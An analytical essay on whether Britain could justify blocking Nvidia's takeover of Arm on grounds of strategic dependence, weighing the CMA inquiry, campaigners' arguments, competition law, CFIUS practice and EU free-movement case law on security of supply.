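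The risk to Britain's autonomy in defence is the purest example of dependence on the list, and DCMS gave it a single sentence. The three verbs in that sentence, "develop, operate or support", cover the stages of a weapon's life. A British company that builds an Arm core into a missile's guidance unit needs a licence and some help from Arm's engineers to develop the unit. To operate the missile, the armed forces need the continuing right to use the design, and perhaps permission to export the missile to an ally. To support it, someone has to be able to diagnose and repair faults in a processor that may be twenty years old. Arm's owner could cause trouble at any of these stages without changing the design.

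The owner would not need to harm competition either. Nvidia did not make missiles, so neglecting the core would not have hurt a rival missile maker. A competition regulator could find every relevant market healthy while the Ministry of Defence struggled to keep the missile in service. If dependence can justify blocking a takeover that competition law would allow, it does so in cases like this.

The CMA's inquiry group allowed for such a case. In its issues statement, it planned to consider security risks that resulted from a loss of competition and, separately, any that did not. It also noted that the Enterprise Act requires a loss of competition to be "substantial" but sets no minimum for harm to national security. The group proposed to assess how serious and how likely each risk was and how large its effects might be, and would then have weighed the risks in combination.

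### How much weight the letter can bear

Dorries did not have to establish that any of the five risks was real, because a minister can refer a takeover on the belief that something "is or may be the case". Her letter was even more tentative on national security, stating her belief that it "is or may be the case" that the acquisition "may" operate against the public interest. The inquiry group would have applied a much stricter test, asking whether harm to the public interest was more likely than not. A one in five chance of losing support for a weapons system could easily satisfy the minister's test. The group might have dismissed that risk, or might have decided that the chance was itself harmful enough. The Act does not specify which approach is right.

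The evidence behind the letter is also secret. Neither the NCSC's advice nor the separate advice that the Ministry of Defence gave to DCMS has ever been published. The inquiry group started from both and wrote a section of its issues statement describing each way the deal might harm national security, then removed the whole section from the published version at the government's request.

The claim that nobody suspected Nvidia of spying is true of the five published risks, but the unpublished advice may include a worry about tampering. The group described the minister's concerns as covering product security, cyber security more broadly and the use of "architecture IP", and tampering could fit under the first two. The advice may also list specific defence systems that Britain could not maintain without Arm, which would make the dependence argument much stronger than it looks in the letter.

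### What outsiders told the regulator

The CMA's July 2021 report gives a better idea of the arguments people were making. Its national security section summarises representations from six unnamed third parties, but the CMA gave no opinion on whether they were right.

Several of the six began with how much depends on Arm. One said that Arm's licensees directly or indirectly supply thirteen sectors of critical national infrastructure, including energy, health, water and civil nuclear power. It also said that some of those licensees had been critical to Britain's response to COVID-19. Another ranked Arm among the most strategic companies for Britain and Europe, alongside Airbus, Rolls-Royce, Volkswagen and ASML.

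That last list shows how easily the argument can be applied too broadly. ASML makes chip-printing machines that nobody else can supply, so it would meet Moran's test for a credible threat to withhold supply. Volkswagen is a large employer, but it would fail the test because a government that lost access to its cars could buy another company's. The thirteen sectors are also weak evidence. They show that Arm's designs are used everywhere, which is undisputed, but not which services would fail, or how soon, if Arm's new owner restricted access to those designs.

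The next concerns were about sovereignty, which the CMA explained as Britain's ability to act independently of other countries. Three third parties objected that an American owner would make Britain more dependent on the United States. Two of them expected the merged company to fall under American export rules, so that the American government would make decisions that belonged to the British government. One warned that British companies with Arm technology in their products might have to compete with American firms for American export licences. Another third party feared that foreign countries could threaten Britain with "shortages, unjustifiable cost increases" and worse.

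One third party also feared a "single gatekeeper", arguing that Nvidia would control both the general-purpose processors and the graphics processors on which critical computing relies. The CMA's competition findings give this some support, since they put Nvidia's share of graphics processors for data centres at over 90%. The third party predicted that the merged company would first distort competition in data centres and later hold back "edge" computing, in which a phone or a car does the work itself instead of sending it to a data centre. It expected Britain to end up with fewer suppliers for its infrastructure.

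The gatekeeper argument came with a warning that the merged company would be a "single point of failure", because Britain would have no alternative to its products and it would be an obvious target for attack. This is a worry about espionage and sabotage by outsiders, not by Nvidia. The warning is only partly convincing. Arm's designs were already in most phones before the bid, so an attacker who stole or altered them could do widespread damage without a merger. After a merger, the same break-in might also have exposed Nvidia's designs.

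One third party raised an unusually narrow concern, which applied only if GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had access to Arm's instruction set for national security purposes. GCHQ might then lose that access, or its influence over the design, after the sale. In that case, dependence on Arm would harm an intelligence agency directly. The third party did not know whether GCHQ had any such arrangement. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, would have known, but its advice is secret.

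Some of the people who opposed the deal stood to lose money from it. The CMA's competition case drew heavily on detailed submissions from customers and competitors, many of whom bought designs from Arm and competed with Nvidia to sell chips. The six who wrote about security may have included such companies. The gatekeeper submission reads as though it came from inside the industry. It sorts companies into a data-centre camp with Nvidia, Marvell and Fujitsu and an edge camp with Qualcomm, Apple and Samsung, and predicts how the two will compete. A company that fears higher prices has an incentive to describe its problem as a danger to the nation. But Arm's customers know better than anyone how hard it would be to manage without Arm, so their evidence about switching deserves more trust than their views on what Britain's national security requires.

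### Hauser's three questions

The most prominent opponent was Hermann Hauser, who helped to found Arm. In October 2020 he wrote to Tom Tugendhat, chair of the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee. The Guardian's *Arm co-founder* (2020) reported the letter on 12 October, and the British news site Reaction printed it in full. Hauser said that he no longer owned shares in Arm and could speak freely. But he did have an alternative plan to promote, under which the government would help to list Arm on the stock market and keep a "golden share" that would let it veto a later sale.

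Hauser asked every country to put three questions to itself about any critical technology:

1. Does the country have the technology itself?
2. If not, does it have several suppliers from different countries that are stable and reliable?
3. If not, does it have guaranteed, unrestricted access for at least five years to the one or few suppliers in a single country?

If the answer to all three is no, Hauser argued, the country must do whatever it takes to change one of them to yes. Otherwise it must accept that another nation, "however friendly at present", can decide whether it may use its own computing infrastructure. He doubted that anyone would accept this for water or electricity. He thought the sale to Nvidia would make all three answers no.

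This is a better test than a simple rule against foreign ownership. The question about several suppliers is much like Moran's check on market concentration, except that the suppliers must also come from different countries. Moran's example of Nikon and Canon shows why that helps. They were separate companies making the same equipment, but the Japanese government could have put pressure on both.

The test depends heavily on what it means to "have" a technology. Under Nvidia, Arm's headquarters and many of its engineers would have stayed in Cambridge. Hauser still answered no, because control would have moved to America, in particular through export rules. Nvidia argued that designs originating in Britain would stay outside those rules. Hauser replied that Nvidia planned to add its own graphics designs to Arm's licences and would surely bring in its Californian engineers, which he said would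 "contaminate" Arm's designs with American technology. Whether the rules work that way is a legal question, but his argument fails if they don't.

A guarantee of access for five years would also satisfy Hauser's third question without a block, though he may not have intended this. He listed conditions the government should demand if it let the deal proceed: legally binding promises to protect jobs, to license Arm's designs even-handedly, and to keep those designs free of American technology that would trigger the export rules. His dependence argument therefore supports either blocking the deal or securing guarantees as good as a block.

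Hauser also argued in the letter that Arm gave Britain bargaining power. He called it "the Switzerland of the semiconductor industry" because it supplied everyone, and said every important chip company had an Arm licence. He wrote that nobody in Britain had realised how powerful this position was until the United States began to use access to technology as a weapon. He wanted Britain to keep it for trade negotiations. In January 2021 he and BCS, the British professional body for computing, repeated the point in a joint submission to the CMA, *Anticipated acquisition by NVIDIA of Arm's Intellectual Property Group business* (2021), which called Arm arguably Britain's "sole remaining bargaining chip" in the struggle for technological sovereignty. Almost the same words appear in the CMA's summary of the six security representations, so their submission was very probably one of the six.

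Keeping Arm for leverage is a different aim from avoiding dependence, because leverage comes from making other countries fear losing their processors. If Britain may keep Arm for that purpose, Arm's customers in Japan, Germany or America have as much reason to distrust British control as Hauser had to distrust American control. A minister defending a block on security grounds would do better to leave out the leverage argument.

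BCS also cited a September 2020 survey of its members. Of the more than 1,700 who responded, 70% wanted the government to intervene and 95% thought it important for Britain to keep ownership and control of significant technology companies. The respondents were computing professionals who chose to answer a survey about a controversial sale. Their answers are useful evidence of how the profession felt, but they don't help much in judging whether Nvidia's ownership would have endangered anyone.

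### Mandelson on security of supply

Peter Mandelson, a former business secretary, attacked the deal in the same month as Hauser. In City A.M.'s *Lord Mandelson urges UK to block 'short-sighted' Arm takeover*, he called it a direct threat to the "security of supply and sovereignty" of Britain and Europe. He argued that once Nvidia owned Arm, it could decide what Arm did and whom it supplied, and would stop Arm from acting against Nvidia's corporate interest. Nvidia had promised to keep Arm neutral and in Britain, but Mandelson thought such guarantees "not worth the paper they're written on".

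This is a simple form of the dependence argument. It requires only that Nvidia would run Arm for its own benefit and that Britain's benefit might differ. It holds even if Nvidia is not hostile and the American government does nothing. Mandelson also complained of a double standard, since a Chinese buyer would have caused immediate alarm. He evidently thought that an American owner's power over supply was also cause for alarm.

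Yet Mandelson wanted the government to block the deal on competition grounds. Hauser and BCS also argued from competition, in a section of their submission headed "Losing Technological Sovereignty is anti-competitive". They had a practical reason, since in January 2021 the CMA was asking only about competition and no minister had yet raised national security. Still, the leading critics do not seem to have cared much which legal power the government used, and they made little effort to show why competition law would be inadequate.

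### The argument as a whole

Nobody in the case wrote the whole argument down in one place. Assembled from the minister's letter, the outsiders' representations and the two campaigners, it goes roughly like this:

1. Britain's defence, government and essential services need processors that use Arm's designs, and need those designs to be secure.
2. They could not replace the designs quickly enough to avoid serious harm if supply stopped or quality fell.
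3. The sale would let Nvidia, or the American government acting through it, restrict or neglect the designs for reasons unrelated to Britain's needs.
4. After the sale, Britain could not count on promises, contracts or regulators to prevent this.
5. A government may act to prevent such a loss of control without showing that anyone intends to cause it.

Conclusion: the British government may block the sale on national security grounds, even though the buyer is friendly and nobody suspects it of spying.

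The need for Arm's designs is the easiest step to accept, although the public evidence is about the economy in general rather than particular defence systems. The evidence that the designs are hard to replace comes mostly from the CMA's competition inquiry, which studied chip companies in commercial markets and found significant barriers to switching. An army may find switching harder, because its equipment lasts longer, or less urgent, because it can stockpile chips.

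Among the critics, Hauser would have accepted binding promises from Nvidia, but Mandelson would not. DCMS leaned towards Mandelson's view, at least on the commitments Nvidia had offered by then, which Dorries and the NCSC thought insufficient.

Most of the disagreement about dependence is over whether, in principle, a government must show bad intent before blocking a takeover. The best reason not to require this is that intentions change more easily than ownership. Nvidia's managers in 2020 may have intended to treat British customers well, but managers and presidents are eventually replaced. A minister who approves the sale has to judge how an owner will behave for decades, and nobody in 2020 could have had evidence of what that owner would want in 2040. If ministers may act only on evidence of bad intent, they will usually get it after the sale, when they can no longer block the deal and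 would find it difficult to unwind.

Recent events have made British MPs more receptive to this reasoning. In a Commons debate in March 2026, the MP Martin Wrigley proposed defining sovereign technology as something "a foreign power could not switch off" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July the Commons science and technology committee warned that British scientists could lose access to key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reported that the committee's example was the American government's decision to restrict the latest models of Anthropic, an American AI company. The example supports Hauser's point about friendly nations, but it is an imperfect guide to Arm. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own servers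 within hours, while a phone with an Arm core keeps working whatever Arm's owner decides. Wrigley's definition would protect Britain from a sudden loss of service, but the greater danger with processor designs is slower, as new cores and repairs fail to arrive.

A serious objection is that a rule that ignores intent would let governments block almost any takeover, since every country depends on foreigners for thousands of important goods. The first two steps narrow the rule to a small number of companies whose products are both essential and very hard to replace. They exclude steel, cars and most kinds of software because buyers have other suppliers. A government that skipped those steps and relied on the word "sovereignty" would have no such limit.

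The argument is weakest in its claim about what the sale would change. Arm had belonged to SoftBank since 2016, so Britain already depended on a foreign-owned licensor when Nvidia made its bid. If dependence on a foreign owner were enough to justify a block, the government should have stopped SoftBank too. Hauser did oppose that sale, because he thought Britain would find it harder to protect Arm's independence under a foreign owner. But he also conceded that SoftBank had kept its word. He explained that, as a financial investor, SoftBank had no chips of its own to favour and earned more when Arm supplied everyone.

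Supporters of a block have to explain why Nvidia would have been a worse owner of Arm than SoftBank. They could cite Nvidia's rivalry with Arm's customers or American export rules, but both reasons go beyond dependence, since a competition regulator would investigate the first and the second concerns the conduct of the buyer's government. The argument closest to dependence is that SoftBank's interest in selling to everyone happened to protect Britain, and the sale would have removed that protection without a dependable replacement. On that view, a government should also worry about a buyer with no chip business and a harmless home government if it planned to close the parts of Arm that the armed forces rely on.

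## The case that dependence is a matter for competition law

Nvidia, unlike SoftBank, competed with Arm's customers, and competition authorities already investigate that kind of rivalry. People who would leave dependence to competition law accept that countries rely on Arm, but they argue that an owner will restrict supply only if it has the power to do so and something to gain. A competition authority that finds both can stop the deal. If it finds neither, in their view, a minister who blocks the deal on security grounds is guarding against a restriction the owner has no reason to impose.

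NVIDIA and Arm's *Anticipated Acquisition by NVIDIA Corporation of Arm Limited*, a submission to the CMA dated 20 December 2021, makes the factual case for this view. It responds to the CMA's competition findings and does not address national security. Still, an owner with no power or motive to cut off Qualcomm would also be a less alarming supplier for everyone else.

### Power and motive

In competition law, foreclosure means harming rivals by refusing them something they need, raising its price or lowering its quality. Nvidia and Arm denied that the merged company could do this. They argued that Nvidia could not cut off Intel and AMD, which supplied more than 95% of data-centre processors, because both used their own x86 designs. Apple and Qualcomm, they said, could design their own cores under architecture licences, and other customers had long contracts and lasting rights to make the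 chips they had designed. They also argued that Nvidia could not degrade the connections between its products and a rival's processor, because each customer chooses the interfaces on its own chip.

The companies added that if Arm had real market power, it would be making a great deal of money. Its revenue had been fairly flat while Apple, Qualcomm and Amazon prospered. This is weak evidence that Arm lacked market power, because it may have kept prices low to attract customers. A new owner with chips to sell might also use Arm's position differently.

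Their argument about motive is better. Arm licenses designs for chips that reach the market years later, so refusing a licence would cost Nvidia income immediately and bring it extra chip sales much later, if at all. Nvidia would also be hurting companies it needed, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google bought its products and had to adapt their software to them. According to the submission, the CMA had found no Nvidia document suggesting such a plan.

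The CMA suspected a motive mainly because Nvidia earned far more from selling chips than Arm did from licensing designs. Suppose a rival of Nvidia sells 100,000 server processors a year at $1,000 each and pays Arm a 2% royalty, or $2 million. Nvidia makes $500 profit on each of its own processors. If Nvidia refuses the rival a new core and the rival's product disappears, Nvidia loses the $2 million but gains $500 on each sale it wins from the rival. It breaks even if it wins 4,000 of the 100,000 lost sales, or 4%. If it also gives up a $10 million licence fee, spread over five years of sales, the break-even share rises to 8%.

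Those thresholds are low, which favours the CMA. Nvidia and Arm replied, in effect, that nearly all the lost buyers would choose Intel or AMD, and that Nvidia would wait years for the few it won while offended customers retaliated elsewhere. The dispute therefore depends on where buyers would go, which competition authorities are experienced at estimating from sales figures and customers' evidence.

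Arm's customers were divided. The submission names MediaTek, Broadcom and Marvell as supporters of the deal, and says they wanted Arm's own engineers to be stronger. Qualcomm, which could design its own cores, was the most public opponent, and Nvidia and Arm suggested that Qualcomm would gain if Arm's cores fell behind. The customers' support is some evidence that they did not expect to be cut off, since companies that rely on Arm's cores had the most to fear from that, but the evidence is weaker if they expected favourable terms in return.

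The argument about motive does not fully address security. An owner would lose a great deal of money by driving away Qualcomm but almost none by neglecting the army's encryption devices, and that neglect would not count as foreclosure.

### The forecast that an independent Arm would retreat

Nvidia and Arm also argued that blocking the deal would weaken competition. SoftBank intended to sell Arm one way or another, and had rejected a share listing in 2019 and again in early 2020. Simon Segars, then Arm's chief executive, said the pressure for quick growth and profit "would suffocate our ability to invest, expand, move fast and innovate". In their submission, the companies predicted that a listed Arm would fall back on phones and small connected devices, leaving data centres and personal computers to Intel, AMD and a few rich companies with their own Arm-compatible designs.

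If blocking the sale would leave the country with fewer suppliers of server processors, a minister worried about dependence should have approved it.

Arm listed its shares on Nasdaq in September 2023. The figures in the table come from Arm's filings, as compiled by edgar.tools, a company accounts site. Arm's financial year ends on 31 March.

| Financial year | Revenue | Research and development | Research as a share of revenue | Operating profit |
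|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.23 billion | $1.98 billion | 61% | $0.11 billion |
| 2025 | $4.01 billion | $2.07 billion | 52% | $0.83 billion |
| 2026 | $4.92 billion | $2.78 billion | 56% | $0.90 billion |

Arm's results in the first full year after the listing were a little like the forecast. Revenue grew by 24% and research spending by only 5%, so most of the extra money became profit. The next year did not fit the forecast at all, because research spending rose by 34%. Arm (2026) reported 8,058 engineers, 16% more than a year earlier. Some of the increase in research spending came from paying staff in shares, but Arm's own adjusted measure of that spending rose even faster, by 43%.

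Research spending has kept climbing since, at the expense of profit. In July, Arm (2026) reported an operating margin of only 7.1% for the quarter to June. In the following quarter, Arm spent $857 million on research, or 59% of revenue, and its net profit fell by 45%, according to 凤凰网's *Arm第二财季营收14.43亿美元增27%，GAAP净利润1.30亿美元降45%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Whatever pressure shareholders put on Arm, it did not make the company cut research to protect its earnings.

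Arm did not abandon data centres either. The submission put Arm-based processors at no more than 5% of that market in 2020. 凤凰网 reported that, by Arm's count, the Arm-based share of servers at the largest cloud companies rose from 15% in 2024 to more than half in 2025. The two sources' figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers every data centre and the second only Arm's best customers, but no plausible correction would show Arm retreating from the market.

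About a fifth of personal computers shipped worldwide now use Arm's instruction set, but that includes Apple's, and Apple designs its own cores. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much Arm invested in cores for other companies.

The submission's forecast about data centres, which should have worried regulators most, was wrong. But independence was not necessarily why Arm did better there than forecast. The AI boom created demand for server processors that few people expected in 2021, and Nvidia now designs an Arm-based one, called Vera. Arm might have invested even more under Nvidia. SoftBank also sold only about a tenth of Arm in the listing, so the company did not face the scattered, impatient shareholders described in the submission.

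The recent growth may also be less steady than it looks. Hsiao (2026), in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*, pointed out that most of the latest increase came from licensing deals, while smartphone royalties slowed. Licensing income fluctuates with the timing of a few large contracts.

Later events have better supported another of the submission's claims, that independence would not keep Arm neutral. Nvidia and Arm said that Arm already sold some customers early access to faster designs, held stakes in Ampere and Marvell but not in their competitors, and would always favour whoever paid best. Nvidia, by contrast, was offering binding promises of equal treatment, which a separate licensing company would carry out. Arm has since begun selling its own data-centre chip, developed with Meta, and in May 2026 it reported more than $2 billion of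 demand for the chip over two years. It has also tried to raise its fees for phones. According to heise online, Arm apparently wanted at one point to base those fees on the price of the whole device, but failed.

An independent Arm has acquired much the same conflict of interest that the CMA feared from Nvidia, without a takeover. Investment screening starts with a purchase, so it could not have caught this. The law against abusing a dominant position applies regardless of who owns the company or for how long. This is a strong reason to prefer competition law if the concern is that a licensor will start to favour its own chips.

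The same history counts against relying on a competition authority's judgement at the time of a merger. In 2021 Nvidia and Arm could argue that data centres had little to lose because they hardly used Arm. Five years later that argument would be much harder to make, and an authority that had accepted it could not easily have reopened the case. The spending totals also do not show which cores received the money. Arm could double its research budget for data centres without updating the small core in an army radio.

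### Whether antitrust law is adequate

In the United States, the President may block a purchase only if other laws are inadequate, which might leave dependence to the competition authorities. CFIUS must likewise determine that existing law does not provide "adequate and appropriate authority" to protect national security before it imposes terms on a deal or refers it to the President. Antitrust law is not excluded from this test, unlike the committee's own statute and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict foreign dealings in a declared emergency.

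The Clayton Act, the main American merger law, prohibits purchases that may substantially lessen competition. The FTC wanted to use antitrust law to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm outright. If Nvidia had been foreign, its lawyers could have argued that CFIUS should not intervene, because if a court forbids the purchase, the buyer never gets the power to withhold anything. That argument seems right for any harm that Nvidia could cause only by first weakening its rivals.

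This argument does not work for the imaginary case of Brandt, which planned to drop Calder's small radio core. If other companies sell similar cores to the general market, the purchase does not lessen competition, so antitrust law gives the government no authority to act. The FTC could not even ask Brandt to promise to support the radios, because there would be no injury to competition for that promise to repair.

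In a harder case between these two, the FTC could sue but would probably lose because its evidence about future prices is weak. One reading is that the law is still adequate, since it lets a court act if the evidence is good enough. Another is that a law written to protect competition is never "appropriate" for protecting security, even when it happens to stop the same deal. The first reading fits the idea of a backup power better. The second would remove most of the condition's meaning, because few ordinary laws have national security as their purpose.

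Courts are unlikely to settle the point because Congress barred them from reviewing the President's findings. Britain's National Security and Investment Act has no equivalent condition, but a minister's final order must be necessary and proportionate. A company could argue that an order is unnecessary if the CMA is about to prohibit the deal.

### Oil and gravel

European judges have had to decide when a concern about supply counts as a matter of public security. EU treaties allow companies from one member state to sell goods in another and to set up or buy businesses there. A government may restrict those freedoms for reasons of public security, but it has to defend the restriction before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

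The restriction in Campus Oil, decided in 1984, was an Irish rule that made importers of petroleum products buy up to 35% of their needs from a state-owned refinery in Ireland, at prices set by a minister. Six oil traders challenged it. The Court accepted that such a rule could be justified, because a country must have a minimum supply of petroleum at all times. *Campus Oil Limited*, a German case note, stresses that the Court relied on the existence of the state and not on economic considerations.

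The Irish example on balance supports those who would block a takeover on dependence alone, because Ireland did not have to show that any foreign supplier was hostile. But the Irish rule covered only part of each importer's purchases, and it kept a refinery open without stopping anyone from buying a company.

Huhta (2023), in *The Evolution of the Public Security Defence in EU Free Movement Law*, traced the Court's energy cases from Campus Oil to rulings in 2020 and 2021 and found that the Court had steadily narrowed the public security defence, even as societies came to depend more on energy. Under EU law, member states are increasingly expected to rely on a shared market for their security and to accept that they depend on one another.

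Xella Magyarország, a German-owned Hungarian maker of concrete building materials, wanted to buy a Hungarian company that quarried gravel, sand and clay. The Hungarian minister for innovation and technology prohibited the purchase to protect supplies to builders. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-106/22* (2023) rejected this justification because regional supplies of these materials are not a "fundamental interest of society". Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Check out my gravel pit* (2023) noted that the Court contrasted them with petroleum, telecommunications and energy, where security of supply does qualify.

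Hungary also failed on the facts. *The Xella Judgment* (2023), a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reports that the Court saw no evidence of a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to supplies. A government therefore needs both a qualifying interest and proof of a threat to it. CEE Legal Matters' *Nothing is cast in concrete except for the free movement of capital* explains that governments also may not use security as cover for purely economic aims.

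Hungary lost on similar grounds in the CJEU's *Commission v Hungary* (January 2026). Hungary said its measures, which included an extra mining fee, were managing supply pressures and stabilising the construction industry. Courthouse News reported that the judges again refused to treat steady supplies of sand, gravel and cement as a sufficient reason for such measures.

The Court would probably treat the interest in protecting a processor licensor like the interest in protecting petroleum supplies, because phone networks and power grids run on chips and the Court already protects telecommunications and energy. A government could reasonably argue that protecting the chip designs protects those services. The threat would be harder to prove, since installed chips keep working after the supply of new cores ends, whereas an economy that loses its oil soon stops. A government that pointed only to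 the number of devices containing Arm's designs would probably lose. It would have a stronger case if it named the equipment that would fail, said how soon, and explained why a stockpile or a supply contract would not be enough.

A member state also has more room to refuse an American company that buys directly rather than through an EU subsidiary, because that company cannot rely on the EU's freedom of establishment. CEE Legal Matters' *ECJ gives its judgment in the Xella case* explains that the EU's screening regulation covered buyers organised under the law of a non-EU country, and covered EU companies under foreign control only if the arrangement was an artificial way round the rules. A genuine German subsidiary of an American chip maker would have the same protection as Xella.

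In January 2024 the European Commission proposed revised screening rules that would also cover EU companies under non-EU control. The rules would do little to change the valid reasons for blocking a takeover, because freedom of establishment comes from the treaty, which a regulation cannot override. A member state that blocked the German subsidiary would still need to show a serious threat to a fundamental interest.

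### Protectionism and the courts

Xella shows why many lawyers distrust security of supply as a reason for blocking takeovers. Almost every product has some use in defence or in a vital service, so a government that wants to protect local owners, jobs or votes can nearly always find a supply argument. Takiguchi, in *Economic Security as National Security*, argues that the American government has increasingly merged economic and security interests since the 2010s, in tariffs and export controls as well as in reviews of foreign investment.

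One of Takiguchi's examples is U.S. Steel. President Biden blocked its sale to Nippon Steel of Japan in January 2025, after a review that had become entangled in an election campaign. Japan is an ally, and Moran had used steel as an example of a product that buyers can easily get elsewhere. Within six months, President Trump allowed the same purchase, on conditions. The two presidents' different decisions are hard to reconcile with a stable idea of what security required.

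American courts can do little about a President's decision to block a purchase, because the statute that grants this power also shields the President's actions and findings from judicial review. Takiguchi adds that Supreme Court precedents would protect most of them even without that clause. The one notable success for a foreign investor came in 2014, when an appeals court held that the government had denied due process to Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farm projects in Oregon. The court objected that the government had not let Ralls see and answer the unclassified evidence, but it did not consider whether the wind farms were dangerous.

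Antitrust law gives companies much more protection than national security review does. The FTC would have had to prove its case against Nvidia at a trial, where Nvidia could question the FTC's witnesses and call its own. In Britain, the CMA set out detailed competition findings, so Nvidia and Arm could reply market by market.

The most persuasive argument for relying on competition law is that nobody checks security decisions. But it supports a narrower conclusion than its advocates want, because the obvious remedy is to let someone check those decisions. Takiguchi would leave the President's power in place but have Congress let courts set aside decisions that exceed or abuse it, while deferring to the government on security. Courts could also consider whether other laws were adequate, so a foreign buyer could argue that antitrust law already dealt with the danger.

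### What competition law leaves out

Merger control protects customers from higher prices, worse products and slower innovation. It gives most weight to harms that affect a lot of trade and are likely to happen fairly soon. Those priorities are sensible for a market in peacetime but suit a defence ministry badly, because its purchases are small, its equipment lasts for decades, and it worries most about events that will probably never happen.

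One difficulty with relying on competition law is the period it considers. An army that has just chosen a core for a new radio needs to know who will be repairing it in fifteen years, but when the CMA asks whether new competitors would undo the harm from a merger, it normally counts only those likely to enter within about two years. NVIDIA and Arm pointed to this limit when they argued that it should also apply to possible entrants in personal computers and games consoles.

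Competition authorities also count rival companies without considering which governments have power over them. A merger review would treat two rival licensors in the same country as a competitive market, even though their government could put pressure on both, as Japan's could on Nikon and Canon.

The CMA must find that a harm is more likely than not before it can block a takeover. It could not act on a one in fifty chance that a takeover would leave the army without working radios in a war, though a defence minister might reasonably think that risk too high. But if ministers could act on any one in fifty chance of harm, they could block almost every takeover, including the purchase of a gravel pit. The European test falls between these standards. It lets a government act before the harm is probable if it can show a court that the threat is real and that something essential depends on preventing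 it.

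## The case that the buyer's government decides the risk

Some people think a security reviewer should focus almost entirely on which governments could put pressure on a supplier, which competition authorities do not consider. In their view, a country can let an allied company own a processor licensor, however heavily the country depends on the licensor's designs, but should refuse a buyer with ties to a rival state.

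CFIUS's distinction between threat and vulnerability gives this view some support. Britain already depended on Arm when Nvidia made its offer, so the sale would mainly have changed the threat. In the US Treasury's *Letter From Treasury Department To Broadcom And Qualcomm Regarding CFIUS* (2018), the threat includes harm "by an actor through the acquirer", which covers a government that uses a company it does not own.

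Companies usually want to keep selling, but a government can override that motive by giving an order, covering the company's losses or choosing its managers. Allied governments sometimes do this too, as Japan's did when it made Dexel withhold ceramics from an American missile programme. But allies need one another for trade and defence, so a quarrel over processors would hurt them, whereas a rival might welcome the damage. Reviewers also find it easier to establish who backs a buyer today than to predict what its managers will want in twenty years.

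American policy has moved in this direction. In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, President Trump promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries and tighter limits on Chinese purchases of critical technology. The law firm Hogan Lovells considered a January 2026 order against the Chinese-owned company HieFo consistent with the memorandum. But in its *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*, published with that order, the US Treasury denied that the outcome of any one case reveals a general position on particular countries. Officially, a buyer's nationality is evidence about the threat but does not decide the case by itself.

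### What governments said they feared

The table compares the grounds that governments gave in public for seven decisions about chip companies and chip technology. "Unclear" means the official wording could be read as including the ground or not.

| Deal | Buyer | Outcome | Technology transfer | Espionage or tampering | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice (US, 2017) | Fund with Chinese state backing | Blocked | Stated | Unclear | Unclear |
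| Qualcomm (US, 2018) | Broadcom, a Singapore company | Blocked | Not stated | Unclear | Stated |
| Manchester sensor licence (UK, 2022) | Chinese company | Blocked | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Pulsic (UK, 2022) | Hong Kong company | Blocked | Stated | Stated | Not stated |
| FTDI (UK, 2024) | Funds with Chinese state backing | Forced sale | Stated | Unclear | Unclear |
| Agile Analog (UK, 2025) | Delin Ventures | Allowed with conditions | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
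| EMCORE's chip business (US, 2026) | HieFo, under a Chinese citizen's control | Forced sale | Stated | Not stated | Stated |

Technology transfer is among the grounds in every case with a Chinese buyer, but supply is the clearest ground in the Qualcomm case, where the buyer was not Chinese.

Lattice Semiconductor, an American company, makes chips whose circuits customers configure after manufacture. Canyon Bridge, the investment firm that tried to buy it, was newly formed, and one of its backers belonged to Chinese state-owned entities. In September 2017 the White House gave four reasons for blocking the purchase: the potential transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's support for the deal, the importance of "semiconductor supply chain integrity", and the American government's use of Lattice products. "Integrity" could mean protection from tampering, continuity of supply,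 or both.

Dependence was probably a minor part of the Lattice decision. *M&A Lessons Learned from the Blocked Chinese Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor* (2017), a note by the law firm Cooley, repeated reports that Lattice had "largely exited" the defence business, although the American military was still a customer. Conditions on the deal might have dealt with the remaining dependence, but Lattice Semiconductor (2017) announced that CFIUS and the companies had failed to agree on any.

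In 2022 the UK business secretary blocked the University of Manchester from licensing SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, camera sensors developed there that process an image on the same chip that captures it, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. According to the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), the sensors had military as well as civilian uses, and the buyer's access to them might help build capabilities that endangered Britain. The deal would not have made Britain dependent on the buyer, because a licence to one company does not normally stop a university from using its own invention or licensing it to others.

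A month later the same minister stopped a Hong Kong company, Super Orange, from buying Pulsic, a Bristol company that licenses chip design software. Clarke writes in *UK blocks Chinese purchase of EDA company Pulsic* that the software handles placement and routing, when engineers decide where each part of a circuit goes and how wires connect the parts. The government again feared military use. It also feared, according to another *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), that someone could exploit the tools to add features to a chip "without knowledge of the user". A Trojan inserted during placement and routing would not appear in the RTL that a customer had inspected.

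In both British cases, the buyer's government is the most plausible explanation for the decision, although neither notice mentions China's government or explains why the buyer was dangerous. A French company with the same sensor licence would have learned as much, but Britain would probably have worried less about who got the knowledge next. The cases provide little evidence about dependence, because neither notice relies on it. They support a rule about which foreigners should receive sensitive technology, but that rule would not settle whether an ally may own a supplier that is hard to replace.

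### The same buyer in Britain

In the same month that its bid for Lattice failed, Canyon Bridge agreed to buy Imagination Technologies, a British licensor of graphics processor designs, for about £550 million. The deal excluded MIPS, Imagination's American processor business, which went to a separate buyer. British ministers let the purchase go ahead without intervening, so there is no official British statement of grounds to compare with the American one.

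In April 2020, China Reform Holdings, the state-owned investor behind Canyon Bridge, tried to appoint four directors to Imagination's board. Senior managers objected, and British politicians feared that the new directors would move the company's technology to China. The investor dropped the plan after the British government took an interest, but the chief executive and other senior staff left.

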